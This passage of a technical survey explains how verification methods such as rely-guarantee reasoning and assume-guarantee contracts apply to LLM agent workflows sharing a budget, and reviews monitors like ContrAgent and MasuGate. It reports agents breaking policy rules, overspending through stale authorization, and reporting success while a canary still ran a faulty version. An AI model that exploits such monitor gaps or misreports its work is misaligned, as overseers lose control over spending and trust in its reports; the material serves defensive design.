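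The survey *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* calls this a drawback of the method, which works only when all the programs are available and is therefore not compositional. A firm that buys a workflow from a supplier needs the supplier's proof outline as well as its specification. Rewriting one of the 20 workflows can invalidate the combined proof even if the specification stays the same, and it reopens up to 1,900 obligations. Later methods replace the other workflows' proofs with stated assumptions about what those workflows may do.

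Leslie Lamport independently developed an essentially equivalent method. In later notes on his paper *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, he describes the Owicki-Gries method as one way to structure the proof of a single global invariant. For the firm, the invariant would include "if Purchasing is about to pay, then b ≥ 50" and "if Refunds is about to pay, then b ≥ 60". The invariant covers the budget and the current position of every workflow, so the firm is still reasoning about the combined system, though the method lets it do so in small pieces.

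Sometimes a proof needs information that the programs don't store. Suppose Refunds handles two refunds of 30 at once, each with its check and payment in one step, and the firm wants to prove that b goes from 100 to 40. Conditions about b alone can't prove this. Either refund may go first, so the condition after each one has to allow b = 70, and the two conditions together can't imply b = 40.

The proof needs to record which refunds have happened. Owicki and Gries do this with auxiliary variables, which exist only for the proof. Let d₁ and d₂ start at 0, and let each refund set its own variable to 1 in the same step as its payment. Then b = 100 − 30(d₁ + d₂) at all times. Neither refund can change the other's variable, so when both have finished, d₁ and d₂ are both 1 and b must be 40. The firm can then delete both variables, because the program never reads them. The proof can instead refer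 directly to the program's position, as in "the first refund has finished". Lamport, in *Control Predicates Are Better Than Dummy Variables For Reasoning About Program Control*, argues that this strengthens the method and makes the conditions easier to write.

Auxiliary variables make the proofs harder to reuse. Ley-Wild and Nanevski's *Subjective Auxiliary State for Coarse-Grained Concurrency* shows that a proof for two programs that each add to a shared total can't serve as part of a proof for three. The third program needs its own variable, which changes the invariant that the first two proofs relied on. In their alternative, each program tracks two amounts, its own contribution and the combined contribution of all the others. For the budget, the invariant would be that b equals 100 minus their sum. A third refund changes only what "all the others" includes, so the existing proofs still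 apply. They checked the logic's soundness in the proof assistant Coq. The logic covers programs that touch the shared data only while holding a lock.

### Workflows that share nothing

All these obligations become trivial if the workflows have disjoint footprints. If Refunds never writes anything that Purchasing's conditions mention, no step of Refunds can make those conditions false. The firm can establish this from what each workflow touches, without reading either proof.

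Separation logic builds this idea into the proofs. Its main addition to Hoare's logic is the separating conjunction P ∗ Q, which is true of a state that splits into two disjoint parts, one where P holds and one where Q holds. *Separation Logic*, a review article, explains that {P} S {Q} also has a stronger meaning here. Program S must touch nothing outside the part of the state that P describes, apart from any memory it newly acquires. Each proof therefore establishes a footprint as well as a result, and this makes the frame rule possible:

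if {P} S {Q}, then {P ∗ R} S {Q ∗ R}.

R can be any condition on the rest of the state. If the firm proves something about Refunds using only the refund account, the result still holds in a system with a thousand other accounts, and Refunds leaves them all unchanged.

O'Hearn and Brookes extended the logic to programs that run at the same time, in a pair of papers published in 2007. The main rule, as Brookes and O'Hearn, in *Concurrent Separation Logic*, restate it in a 2016 retrospective, is

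if {P₁} S₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} S₂ {Q₂}, then {P₁ ∗ P₂} S₁ ‖ S₂ {Q₁ ∗ Q₂},

where S₁ ‖ S₂ means that the two programs run in parallel. No check for interference is necessary, and nobody needs to see the inside of either proof.

The rule would be unsound with an ordinary "and" in place of ∗. If b starts at 100, a payment of 50 alone leaves 50 and a payment of 60 alone leaves 40. With "and", the rule would conclude that b is both 50 and 40 after the two payments. With ∗, the firm could apply the rule only by splitting the state so that b was in both parts, which is impossible. O'Hearn's 2009 tutorial *Concurrent Separation Logic*, which has the same title as the retrospective, describes this as trying to be in two places at once.

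Two of the firm's workflows can use one table of records and still be separate if they use different rows. Brookes and O'Hearn give a similar example, a program that sorts the two halves of a list at the same time. Older rules treated a change to one entry as a change to the whole list, so proving even this program correct required tracking interference. In separation logic, each half is a separate piece of state. But different names don't guarantee separate state. If the "refund account" and the "supplier account" are two labels for the same bank account, the workflows that use them share it.

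These proofs don't constrain the language model either, so the firm has to enforce the separation, for example by limiting the refund tool's credentials to the refund account.

Partitioning is common. According to *CoAgent*, current multi-agent systems either run one agent at a time, assign each agent its own part of the state to write to, or give each agent a copy of the state and merge the copies at the end.

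The firm could split its daily budget, giving Refunds and Purchasing 50 each. Each proof then involves one account, and the daily limit holds because the two shares add up to 100. But Refunds must refuse a refund of 60, even on a day when Purchasing spends nothing. The problem gets worse with more workflows. Twenty equal shares of 100 come to 5 each, so no workflow could make a payment of 6.

### Sharing a budget without cross-checks

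Concurrent separation logic also lets workflows share state, provided that they use it one at a time. The firm attaches an invariant I to a shared resource r, such as the budget. While nobody is using the resource, I must hold. A workflow that gains access may assume I, may break it temporarily and must restore it before letting go. As a rule:

if {(P ∗ I) and B} S {Q ∗ I}, then {P} with r when B do S {Q}.

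The command "with r when B do S" waits until the resource is free and B is true, then runs S with exclusive access. For Purchasing, I is b ≥ 0, B is b ≥ 50 and S is the payment, so the firm has to prove

{b ≥ 0 and b ≥ 50} b := b − 50 {b ≥ 0}.

This is true, and it doesn't mention Refunds. The proof for Refunds is just as short, and a refund of 60 goes through whenever there is enough money. A new workflow requires only one such proof for each of its payments.

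In exchange, a workflow must give up what it learned about a resource when it releases that resource. If Purchasing checks that b ≥ 50 and then releases the budget, it may afterwards assume only that b ≥ 0. The version of Purchasing that overspent therefore has no proof in this logic.

The invariant must also specify which part of the state it covers. John Reynolds found that the rules could prove a false conclusion if an invariant was vague, such as one that is true of any state. Brookes showed that the rules are sound if every invariant is precise, meaning that at most one part of any state satisfies it. "The budget record holds zero or more" is precise, but "Some account has money in it" isn't, because it doesn't specify which account a workflow takes over when it gains access.

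A workflow can also take part of the shared state for its own exclusive use. In an example from Brookes and O'Hearn, one program puts the address of a piece of memory into a shared buffer and another program takes the address out. The right to use that memory passes from the first program to the buffer and then to the second program, and the proofs record which of them holds it. The firm can treat money the same way. In one short step, Purchasing checks that b ≥ 50, subtracts 50 from b and puts it in a reservation that only Purchasing can use. The language model can then work on the order for several minutes, and no refund can falsify the condition "50 is reserved for this order". The total still can't exceed 100, because every reservation has already come out of b. But if the agent abandons the order, Refunds can't use that 50 until someone returns it to the budget.

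## Can each workflow be verified against assumptions about the others?

The Owicki-Gries method compares finished proofs, so the firm can't be sure of one workflow until it has written all the others. Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, considered this unacceptable for developing software, because a failure in the final comparison may undo a lot of earlier work. Jones therefore wrote the interference into each program's specification. A rely condition limits the changes other programs may make while this one runs, and a guarantee condition limits the changes this program may make. The firm can then verify each workflow against its rely condition and compare only the conditions.

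Both conditions relate the state before a change to the state after it. If b is the budget before and b′ the budget after, then b′ = b means the budget doesn't change, and b′ ≤ b means it never rises. Jones requires each condition to permit doing nothing, and to permit any sequence of permitted changes as a single change. A workflow that pauses for an hour can therefore treat all the changes made in the meantime as one change.

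### Discharging the conditions for a shared budget

Suppose the firm uses the reservations described earlier. Let b be the unreserved money, p the amount reserved for Purchasing, q the amount reserved for Refunds, and s the amount paid out today. Purchasing reserves money by moving 50 from b to p, and pays by moving the 50 from p to s. Refunds does the same with q. Let I be the condition that none of the four numbers is negative and s + b + p + q = 100. A change preserves I if I holds afterwards whenever it held before.

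| | Purchasing | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Rely: other programs | leave p unchanged and preserve I | leave q unchanged and preserve I |
| Guarantee: this workflow | leaves q unchanged and preserves I | leaves p unchanged and preserves I |

The firm has four things to prove:

- Each guarantee implies the other workflow's rely condition. Here the two are identical.
- Every step satisfies its own workflow's guarantee. Reserving takes 50 from b, which was at least 50, and adds it to p. Paying moves it from p to s. The total stays at 100, nothing becomes negative, and neither step touches q. The same argument works for Refunds.
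- Every condition in a workflow's proof is stable under its rely condition, meaning that no permitted change by others can make it false. While the model prepares the order, Purchasing's proof needs p = 50, and the others leave p unchanged.
- The conditions together imply the system-wide rule. I holds in the morning and every step preserves it, so it always holds. Since b, p and q are never negative, s can't exceed 100.

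The version of Purchasing that overspent fails the stability check, because Refunds can make b ≥ 50 false while preserving I. If Purchasing instead relied on b never falling, b ≥ 50 would be stable, but Refunds would have to guarantee never to lower b, so it couldn't pay anyone. The firm can discover this from the specifications alone, before anyone writes the workflows.

The midnight reset counts as another program. If it sets s to 0 and b to 100 while Purchasing still holds 50 from the day before, the total becomes 150, and the agent could pay out 150 the next day. This reset breaks both rely conditions, so it should set b to 100 − p − q instead.

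*Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic* (2025) points out that joining stable conditions with "and" or "or" always gives a stable condition, but a weaker condition that follows from a stable one may be unstable. For Purchasing, p = 50 is stable, but the weaker condition "p = 50 or b ≥ 50" isn't, because when p is 0, Refunds can make it false by lowering b below 50.

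With 20 workflows, each with 10 conditions and 5 writes, the Owicki-Gries method needed 19,000 checks for interference. Rely and guarantee conditions need only 680: 380 comparisons between workflows, 200 stability checks and 100 checks that the writes satisfy their guarantees. Someone who rewrites a workflow but keeps its rely and guarantee conditions has to repeat only 15 of these checks, compared with up to 1,900 under Owicki-Gries. Suppliers also no longer have to hand over their proofs. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) describes a company that builds one component itself and gives an outside manufacturer a contract for the other. If each component meets its own contract, the company knows that the combination meets the overall specification.

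The method has limits that matter for an agent that must finish its work. Jones's version does not handle deadlock, and its conditions describe what is true if a program finishes. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) gives the example of a program that loops forever and changes nothing, yet satisfies the postcondition "false".

### When two workflows assume each other

The proofs for Purchasing and Refunds each assume that the other workflow behaves correctly. Without restrictions, circular arguments like this can prove anything. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses two small programs to distinguish valid circular arguments from invalid ones. One program repeatedly copies d into c, the other repeatedly copies c into d, and both variables start at 0. Each program keeps the variable it writes at 0, provided the other variable is always 0. When the programs run together,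 both variables stay at 0.

If we replace "is always 0" with "eventually becomes 1", each program still meets its specification, because its variable eventually becomes 1 if the other one does. But when the programs run together, both variables stay at 0 forever, so neither promise comes true.

"Always 0" is a safety property. For it to fail, some program would have to be the first to change its variable, and that program would break its guarantee while its assumption still held. "Eventually 1" is a liveness property, so a program can violate it without there being a first moment of violation. Abadi and Lamport call such violations "sins of omission".

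The safety argument is an induction on steps. Each specification must mean that if its assumption holds through step n, its guarantee holds through step n + 1. The starting state satisfies all the guarantees. If all the guarantees hold through step n, they imply that all the assumptions do too, so all the guarantees hold through step n + 1. The guarantees therefore hold at every step, which is why Purchasing and Refunds may each assume that the other preserves I.

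The extra step is essential. Without it, the specifications would be only "if Refunds never overspends, Purchasing never does" and the reverse, and a day on which both overspend would satisfy both. Abadi and Lamport note that the stronger form puts no extra burden on programmers, because a program could take advantage of the weaker one only by predicting that its environment would misbehave. The earliest theorem of this strength that they know of is one Misra and Chandy published in 1981 for safety properties of programs that exchange messages.

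Some specifications also need the assumption that two components never change their outputs in the same step. An agent framework that sends several tool calls at once would have to satisfy this assumption, for example by having the ledger process the calls one at a time.

The firm could easily create a circle of liveness assumptions. Suppose Refunds waits for Purchasing to release its unspent reservation before paying a large refund, while Purchasing keeps the reservation until Refunds has finished for the day. Each workflow finishes if the other does, so each meets its specification, but neither ever finishes. The firm can break the circle by having Purchasing release the money at five o'clock whether or not Refunds has finished. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) avoid circles in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* by arranging an agent's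 safety layers in a chain. Each layer's guarantee holds with a stated probability and serves as the next layer's assumption.

By 1995, Abadi and Lamport had applied their theorem for composing separately specified components only to toy examples. In *Composition*, Lamport later described compositional reasoning as a way to make proofs harder.

### Combining two contracts into one

A firm that has verified two workflows against contracts may want a single contract for the pair, so that it can combine the pair with a third workflow. Benveniste, Damm and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, set out a general theory of such combinations. Treat an assumption A and a guarantee G as sets of traces, and include in each guarantee every trace on which its own assumption fails. The combined contract is then

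G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂),

where ¬ stands for all the traces outside a set. Both guarantees must hold. The combined assumption covers the traces on which both original assumptions hold, and also those on which a guarantee fails, because correct workflows never produce them.

This formula removes assumptions that one workflow satisfies for the other. Suppose Purchasing assumes that the supplier list is correct and that Refunds leaves p alone, while Refunds assumes nothing and guarantees to leave p alone. If the list is correct on a trace and both guarantees hold, then Refunds leaves p alone, so all the assumptions hold. If a guarantee fails, the trace satisfies the second part of the formula. Together, the two workflows therefore assume only that the supplier list is correct.

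The formula does not remove circular assumptions. Let M₁ be the traces on which Purchasing keeps to its limit, and M₂ the traces on which Refunds does. Suppose each workflow assumes that the other keeps to its limit. Both guarantees then hold when both workflows keep to their limits and when neither does. The combined assumption is M₁ ∪ M₂, meaning that at least one workflow keeps to its limit. Something has to rule out the case where both fail, and for safety properties the induction on steps does so.

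### Contracts on an agent's tool calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that applies contracts to language-model agents. ContrAgent records an agent's tool calls as a trace and evaluates simple predicates on them, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, how many times, and with what amount. Contracts combine these predicates with operators such as "always" and "until". For example, a contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorization data, and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. ContrAgent turns the assumption and the guarantee into finite-state machines, which a monitor can use to block a call before it runs or to score a recorded run afterwards. The check doesn't use a language model.

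Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark where customer-service agents in seven areas, such as banking and healthcare, must follow written procedures. In the results below, success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks on which it was correctly stopped or held back.

| Method | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
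| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, safety fell from 94% to 45% when the procedure was only in the prompt, but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. Success with ContrAgent fell to 68%, because a monitor can't complete the task for the agent.

The same contracts can also reveal violations in runs that look successful. On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the area, but never without breaking at least one policy rule. Most of these violations involved a ban on writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, Claude completed between 19% and 59% of tasks in all four attempts without a violation.

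These experiments show that the monitor enforces the contracts it has, but they don't test whether one contract's guarantee discharges another's assumption. ContrAgent checks a library of contracts for conflicts by testing whether all the assumptions and guarantees can hold together on at least one trace. But an assumption is discharged only if it holds on every trace that the other contracts allow. If separate agents ran Purchasing and Refunds, for example, Purchasing's contract could assume that b never falls during an order. The library would pass because a day without refunds would satisfy every contract, but the first refund could break the assumption. Xiao and colleagues leave composition across agents to future work.

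### Assuming that the model does its part

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) verifies workflows before they run. As in GraphFlow, each step has a precondition and a postcondition. A language model writes these conditions, and Lean checks that earlier steps establish each step's precondition. This check can detect a step that reads a field that hasn't been filled in or refers to an earlier conversation it can't see.

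Lean4Agent's proof depends on an assumption, called LLMExec, that whenever a step starts in a context Π that satisfies its precondition, the model can produce some context Π′ that satisfies the postcondition. This is weaker than a safety proof requires, because a step that issues the right refund only one time in ten satisfies LLMExec, and a safety proof has to cover all ten refunds. Moon and Varshney's proof meets that requirement by letting the AI request any action and limiting what the framework then does. Lean4Agent checks LLMExec only on actual runs, using Lean where it can, ordinary programs for some other conditions, and a language model as judge for conditions written only in plain English.

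Agents performed better with workflows that passed verification than with those that failed. Wang and colleagues chose three passing and three failing workflows for each of two benchmarks and ran them with five models. On 50 hard software problems, agents solved an average of 58.27% with the passing workflows and 43.47% with the failing ones. On 100 questions about AI research papers, the averages were 36.60% and 27.53%. With only twelve workflows, other differences between them could explain part of the gap. The experiment also measured only how often agents succeeded, so it doesn't show whether they did less harm.

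In a further test, which is more informative about composition, 21 of 40 workflows for the paper questions failed verification. When Wang and colleagues removed the conditions that apply to the whole workflow, such as a rule that the agent must judge each possible answer independently, only 8 failed. The other 13 had faults that the contracts of individual steps did not reveal.

Lean4Agent also has no equivalent of a rely condition. If one step establishes that 50 is available and a later step needs it, the proof assumes the money is still there, even though another workflow may have spent it in between.

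### The agent as part of its own surroundings

In Jones's setting, a program's surroundings consist of other programs, and somebody can verify each of them. Purchasing's surroundings include Refunds, Reporting and the midnight reset, but also the agent itself when it is working on anything other than this purchase. It can reserve money for the purchase, then remove the reservation a minute later while working on something else.

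*An algebra of synchronous atomic steps* (2016) states the general obligation that each process's guarantee must imply the rely conditions of all the processes around it. For a single agent, this means that guarantees implying Purchasing's rely condition must cover every action the agent can take outside Purchasing, including actions that aren't part of any named workflow.

Suppose Purchasing has reserved 50, which leaves b at 50. Between tasks, an employee asks the agent to tidy up old reservations, and the agent uses a general ledger tool to return the 50 to the budget. Refunds then reserves and pays 60. When the agent goes back to the order, Purchasing pays the 50 that is still reserved according to its proof, and the day's total reaches 110. Refunds and Reporting both kept their guarantees, since the agent was in neither workflow when it returned the 50.

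The firm could treat everything the agent does outside the named workflows as one more workflow, with the guarantee that it leaves p and q unchanged and preserves I. A monitor with complete mediation would have to enforce that guarantee, because the agent's choices outside the workflows follow no program that anyone can verify.

A workflow can be compatible with all the others and still conflict with another run of itself. Purchasing relies on others leaving p alone, but it can't guarantee the same in return because it has to change p. If the agent has two orders open at once, each run breaks the other's rely condition. When one order is cancelled, its run resets p to 0 while the other run still relies on p being 50. Giving every order its own reservation solves this. Jones handles the same problem in an example where several copies of a program search a list for the first suitable item.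 The copies share a variable t, which records the earliest position found so far. Each copy relies on t never rising and guarantees that it will only lower t, so any number of copies can run together.

Under ContrAgent's definitions, an assumption may mention only things that the agent's environment decides, such as tool results, user input and permissions. This excludes the agent's own calls, so Purchasing's contract can't assume that the agent will leave p alone during Refunds. The firm has to write this as a guarantee about the agent, which the monitor then checks on every call in every workflow. This closes the gap between workflows but makes them less independent, since each new contract may restrict what the agent can do in all the existing workflows.

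Telling the agent about the restriction does not replace enforcing it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compares showing agents the state of their task, telling them what it implies, and blocking actions that conflict with it. The first two approaches worked better with more capable agents. The effectiveness of blocking depended on how accurate the recorded state was and did not change with the agent's capability.

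The record that passes from one task to the next is also shared state. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies handoffs between agent roles in which a condition disappears, such as a reviewer's finding that a document still lacks approval for sharing outside the company. When the full state was restored, the next role recognized the obstacle in 99.2% of cases, up from 6.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 0.0%. This is strong evidence for keeping such conditions in the record. But keeping them there works only if the model obeys what it reads, so it doesn't discharge an assumption the way a monitor that blocks the action does.

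### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Jones's method treats missing conditions cautiously. A specification without a rely condition assumes that nothing else changes the shared state, and one without a guarantee condition allows the program to change anything. Two workflows with neither condition therefore fail the comparison, because "anything may change" doesn't imply "nothing changes". The firm has to write the conditions down before it can combine the proofs.

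But the default covers only the state that the models include. The Purchasing model above tracks amounts of money and has no variable for suppliers' bank details. If Reporting corrects a supplier's record and enters the wrong account number, Purchasing will pay the right amount to the wrong account, even though every proof obligation still holds.

Where an assumption does appear in the contract, its failure can spread. Abadi and Plotkin's *A Logical View of Composition* (1993) explains that a system's obligations are void once its environment behaves incorrectly. If something outside the proofs changes p, Purchasing's guarantee no longer applies, and the proof for Refunds, which relies on that guarantee, no longer holds. ContrAgent can watch for broken assumptions, but only those that somebody has written down. It can withhold a tool result that violates one, but this doesn't undo what the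 tool has already done.

Missing conditions seem to be common. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, studied 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. Because a missing check leaves no trace in the code, they had one AI agent read a description of each call's purpose, without seeing the code, and work out which conditions the call needed. Another agent extracted the conditions the code enforced. Each expected condition had to come with a concrete failure it would prevent, and human reviewers checked the results. The programs failed to meet 63% of the expected conditions. Although 82% of the calls had checks both before and after them, only 5.3% met every condition.

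One of these systems, STORM, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests the answer "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The program rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval. The code relies on the model following the format exactly, but nothing enforces this. Weng and colleagues found 60 security weaknesses of various kinds caused by unenforced assumptions like this one, and triggered 38 of them. Small changes that enforced the assumptions stopped all 38.

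Their figures concern contracts between a program and the model it calls, so they don't show how often workflows make unwritten assumptions about each other. ContrAgent's results suggest a similar problem with written policies. Its contracts caught 75.1% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs. Correcting every error in the most influential predicate raised this only to 75.4%, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to gaps in what the contracts covered.

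*Generating Rely-Guarantee Conditions with the Conditional-Writes Domain* (2026) describes a method that automatically derives some of the missing conditions from the programs themselves. The method computes which states one program can reach, turns that program's writes into a guarantee, uses the guarantee as the other program's rely condition, and repeats until nothing changes. In one example, it finds that a program updates x only when z = 1. The firm could apply such a method to its tools' code, but not to the language model, which has no program text that lists its writes.

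Such a method shows what the tools may change, but the firm also has to know what each workflow depends on. Weng and colleagues warn that people who read the code first tend to overlook what it omits. For Purchasing, someone who knows how the firm pays suppliers but hasn't seen the model could list what a correct payment requires. That list would probably include the supplier's account number, and the firm could then add it to the model and require every other workflow to leave it unchanged.

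## What goes wrong when workflows overlap in time?

The methods of Owicki, Gries and Jones require the firm to reason about interference, either by comparing finished proofs or by writing down what each workflow may change. Databases instead control how transactions overlap, so a programmer can write each transaction, a group of reads and writes that belong together, as though nothing else were running. The goal is serializability, which means that overlapping transactions have the same result as running them one at a time in some order.

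Serializability lets separate proofs combine. Suppose every transaction preserves an invariant when it runs alone from a state where the invariant holds. If the transactions run one at a time from such a state, each leaves the invariant true for the next. A serializable execution has the same result as running them one at a time in some order, so it preserves the invariant too. A firm with 20 workflows would need only 20 proofs for each system-wide rule, and none would involve another workflow. The firm would have to trust the software that keeps the executions serializable.

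Each workflow's proof has to cover every starting state where the rule holds. If Refunds has already paid 60, a purchase of 50 breaks the daily limit of 100 even when nothing else is running. A Purchasing workflow that checks only its own limit can therefore break the daily limit, even under serializability.

Locks are the oldest way to get serializability. *The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System* (Eswaran, Gray and colleagues, 1976) showed that a transaction must not request a new lock once it has released one. The purchasing workflow breaks this rule if it locks the budget to check it, unlocks it while the language model prepares the order, and locks it again to pay. The refunds workflow can spend the money while the budget is unlocked.

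Eswaran and colleagues also argued that a transaction needs to lock a logical part of the database, which a condition can describe, instead of particular physical records. Suppose Purchasing adds up today's payments and locks the records it finds. Refunds can still add another payment for today, which makes the total wrong. A lock on "all payments dated today" would prevent this because it also covers payments that don't exist yet.

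### Breaking a rule without writing to the same data

In the earlier example of overspending, both workflows changed the same number. Suppose instead that each keeps its own tally. Let r be the day's refunds and s the day's payments to suppliers, so the rule is r + s ≤ 100. Each workflow reads both numbers but writes only its own. Both numbers start at 0. Before either workflow pays, Refunds checks that 60 is within the limit, and Purchasing checks that 50 is. Both then pay, and the total is 110. If they had run one after the other, in either order, the second would have read the first one's payment and not paid.

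This is write skew, which Berenson and colleagues described in 1995. It can happen under snapshot isolation, which many databases offer and which is a weaker guarantee than serializability. Each transaction reads from a snapshot taken when it started, and the database rejects a transaction only if it writes something that another transaction has changed since then. Refunds and Purchasing write different numbers, so the database accepts both.

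Giving each agent its own part of the state to write to therefore isn't enough. *CoAgent* describes a case measured on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs a company's services. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty version. Another had to prepare a "canary", a copy of one of these services that would later take a small share of live traffic. The first agent listed the faulty services before the canary existed. The second read the faulty version number and created the canary from it before the first made its repairs. Both agents reported success, but the canary was still running the faulty version.

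The two agents wrote to different things. If the repair had come first, the canary would have copied the good version, and if the canary had come first, the repair would have included the canary. The final state matches neither order. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily have avoided this, because every value the agents read was correct when they read it.

### Permission that is out of date by the time the agent uses it

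A monitor can have the same problem as the workflows it supervises. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives an example in which a team has spent 9 of the 10 credits it is allowed per day. Two agents each propose a transfer of 1 credit, from different accounts. The monitor checks each proposal against the total of 9 and allows both, so the team spends 11. Comparing what the transfers write to the accounts would reveal no conflict. They conflict because each transfer changes the team's total, which the monitor relied on when it allowed the other. Peng and Wu call this stale authorization.

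They propose a condition that rules it out, policy-state serializability. The policy state is everything the rules consult, such as spending totals, stock levels and past approvals. Let Sᵢ be the policy state just before operation i. The monitor's decision must be the one its policy gives for Sᵢ, and the state then changes as follows:

Sᵢ₊₁ = the result of applying operation i to Sᵢ, if the decision is "allow"

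Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ, if the decision is "deny".

A set of completed operations satisfies the condition if some order of them fits this pattern and produces the same effects and final policy state as the real run. If one operation finished before another began, it must also come first in the order. The two transfers don't satisfy the condition. Whichever goes first brings the total to 10, and the policy would then deny the other, but the monitor allowed both.

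Peng and Wu built a system called MasuGate to enforce the condition. They prove that every set of completed operations satisfies it under these assumptions:

- Policies are small programs that always finish, change nothing, and read shared state only through registered queries.
- The software that carries out each operation declares everything the decision reads and everything the operation itself reads or writes, leaving nothing out.
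- When the declarations of two operations overlap, MasuGate makes the operations take turns, reserves what one of them needs, or rechecks it before making the decision final.
- Every change to the policy state passes through MasuGate (complete mediation).

The proof orders the operations by when each took effect or, for a refusal, when MasuGate recorded it. If an operation could change what a decision had read, the declarations of the two must overlap. The third assumption then rules out such a change between the check and the moment the decision became final. So each decision was based on the state just before it in the order.

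If a declaration leaves something out, the theorem no longer applies. This is the same weakness as a missing rely condition. For example, if nobody declares that a decision depends on the supplier's account number, MasuGate won't protect that number.

Peng and Wu compared MasuGate with Cedar, an existing policy engine, in a test where 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. With Cedar, the program looked up the total, sent it to Cedar with the request, and made the transfer if Cedar allowed it. An average of 80.8 transfers went through, and in the worst run 31 were stale authorizations. With MasuGate, exactly 50 went through and none were stale. Cedar's decisions were correct for the totals it received, but those totals could change before the transfers happened.

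Two simpler methods, a single lock on the whole system and a hand-written database transaction with the rule in its code, also allowed exactly 50 transfers. MasuGate's advantages are that unrelated operations don't have to wait for each other and that people can change a rule without rewriting trusted code. When each transfer took an extra 10 milliseconds and the transfers drew on 16 separate budgets, MasuGate handled 86.4 transfers a second and the single lock handled 52.7. With no extra delay, the single lock was slightly faster. Five typical rule changes required edits to 4 lines of trusted code with MasuGate and 22 with the hand-written transaction.

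Another test used scripts instead of language models to simulate purchasing under several rules at once. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit has a built-in cost guard that checks and charges each agent's daily cost in one step, and no agent exceeded that limit. But the guard didn't protect team budgets or stock. The toolkit made its decisions about those before the delay for reasoning or approval, and an average of 12.6 of its 71.6 completed orders were invalid. MasuGate completed an average of 70.6 orders, all valid.

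### How much of what the model read must still be true?

Policy-state serializability covers only the state that the rules use. If no rule uses the canary's version number, a monitor could satisfy this condition and still let the canary go live with the faulty version.

He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, consider everything the agent relied on. In their example, an agent reads stock levels, a supplier's certificate, a spending policy and a manager's approval before proposing an order. While the model is working, the issuer revokes the certificate. The agent's copy hasn't changed, so it passes a check for alterations. The database has no information about the certificate, so it can also record the order correctly, even though the order no longer has a valid basis.

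He and Yu distinguish two guarantees. The strict one requires every value the model was shown to be unchanged at the single moment when the order takes effect. The weaker one lets some of those values change, as long as the order passes a fresh check against the current values and policy. They tested a prototype on 28 constructed histories. It prevented every anomaly they introduced and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each commit.

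The weaker guarantee is enough for the firm's daily limit, because whether a payment of 50 fits in the budget doesn't depend on how the model arrived at it. It isn't enough if the agent chose a supplier because it had the lowest price and another supplier has since become cheaper, unless a rule compares the prices again. The strict guarantee would reject that order, but it would also reject the order if an irrelevant value had changed.

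### Approvals that wait for a person

The gap between a decision and its effect is longest when a person has to approve an action. In the earlier example, the agent issued a refund while a manager was considering a supplier's bill. If the agent treats the manager's approval as final, it may overspend. Peng and Wu call this a stale approval.

The firm could check the budget again after the manager answers. This protects the limit, but if the money is gone by then, the purchase fails and the manager's time is wasted. The firm could instead lock the whole budget until the manager answers, so that nobody else can spend from it, or reserve only the amount of the bill.

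Peng and Wu compared these options in a test where one transfer waited about a second for approval while 16 others drew on different budgets and one more competed for the same money. With one lock on the whole system, the approved transfer succeeded, but nothing else could happen while it waited. With a second check, the 16 unrelated transfers went through, but the competing transfer used the money and the approved one failed. Holding only the affected budget, or reserving the amount, let the 16 transfers through and preserved the approval. The system took about a second to refuse the competing transfer under a hold, but could refuse it immediately under a reservation.

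Holds and reservations can block a payment to protect a purchase that the manager then rejects. They also slowed the prototype when it was busy. With 64 clients spread over 64 teams, 18.0% of unrelated transfers finished within the one-second wait with a second check, 12.4% with reservations and 7.5% with holds. But the second check lost every pending approval in that test, while the other two methods lost none.

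### A catalogue of timing errors

The stale generation described earlier, where an agent books a flight for a date that has since changed, is one of five anomalies that Khan defines for agents that share state. The others are:

- **Phantom tool:** an agent plans to use a tool that disappears before the call.
- **Causal cascade:** an agent's work stands although someone has cancelled the work it was based on.
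- **Tool-effect reordering:** an agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one in which it issued them.
- **Split view:** two agents read different copies of the same data and see different values.

Khan wrote detectors for all of these except split view and verified them with Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs. The proofs show that each detector flags a recorded run exactly when it meets a formal condition. For causal cascades, the condition used with an ordinary log is broader than the anomaly, so the detector can give false alarms.

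The rates of stale generation given earlier ranged from 1% to 100%, and further tests suggest that they depend mainly on how the agents share data. In scenarios modelled on public examples for building agents, stale generation occurred in none of the 500 sessions without shared data that agents could change, but in 90 of the 100 sessions where three agents used a common workspace. Khan also found no stale generation in 600 published records of multi-agent runs, few of which had agents reading shared data that others then changed.

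A stale read doesn't always change an agent's decision. Khan gave agents the up-to-date value and checked whether they decided differently. The decision changed in all 43 cases for an agent that reviewed a shared document, in 18 of 33 for one that resolved support tickets, and in none of 100 for one that wrote a definition without depending on what it had read. The firm can therefore treat the detector's count as an upper limit on how many decisions went wrong because of stale reads.

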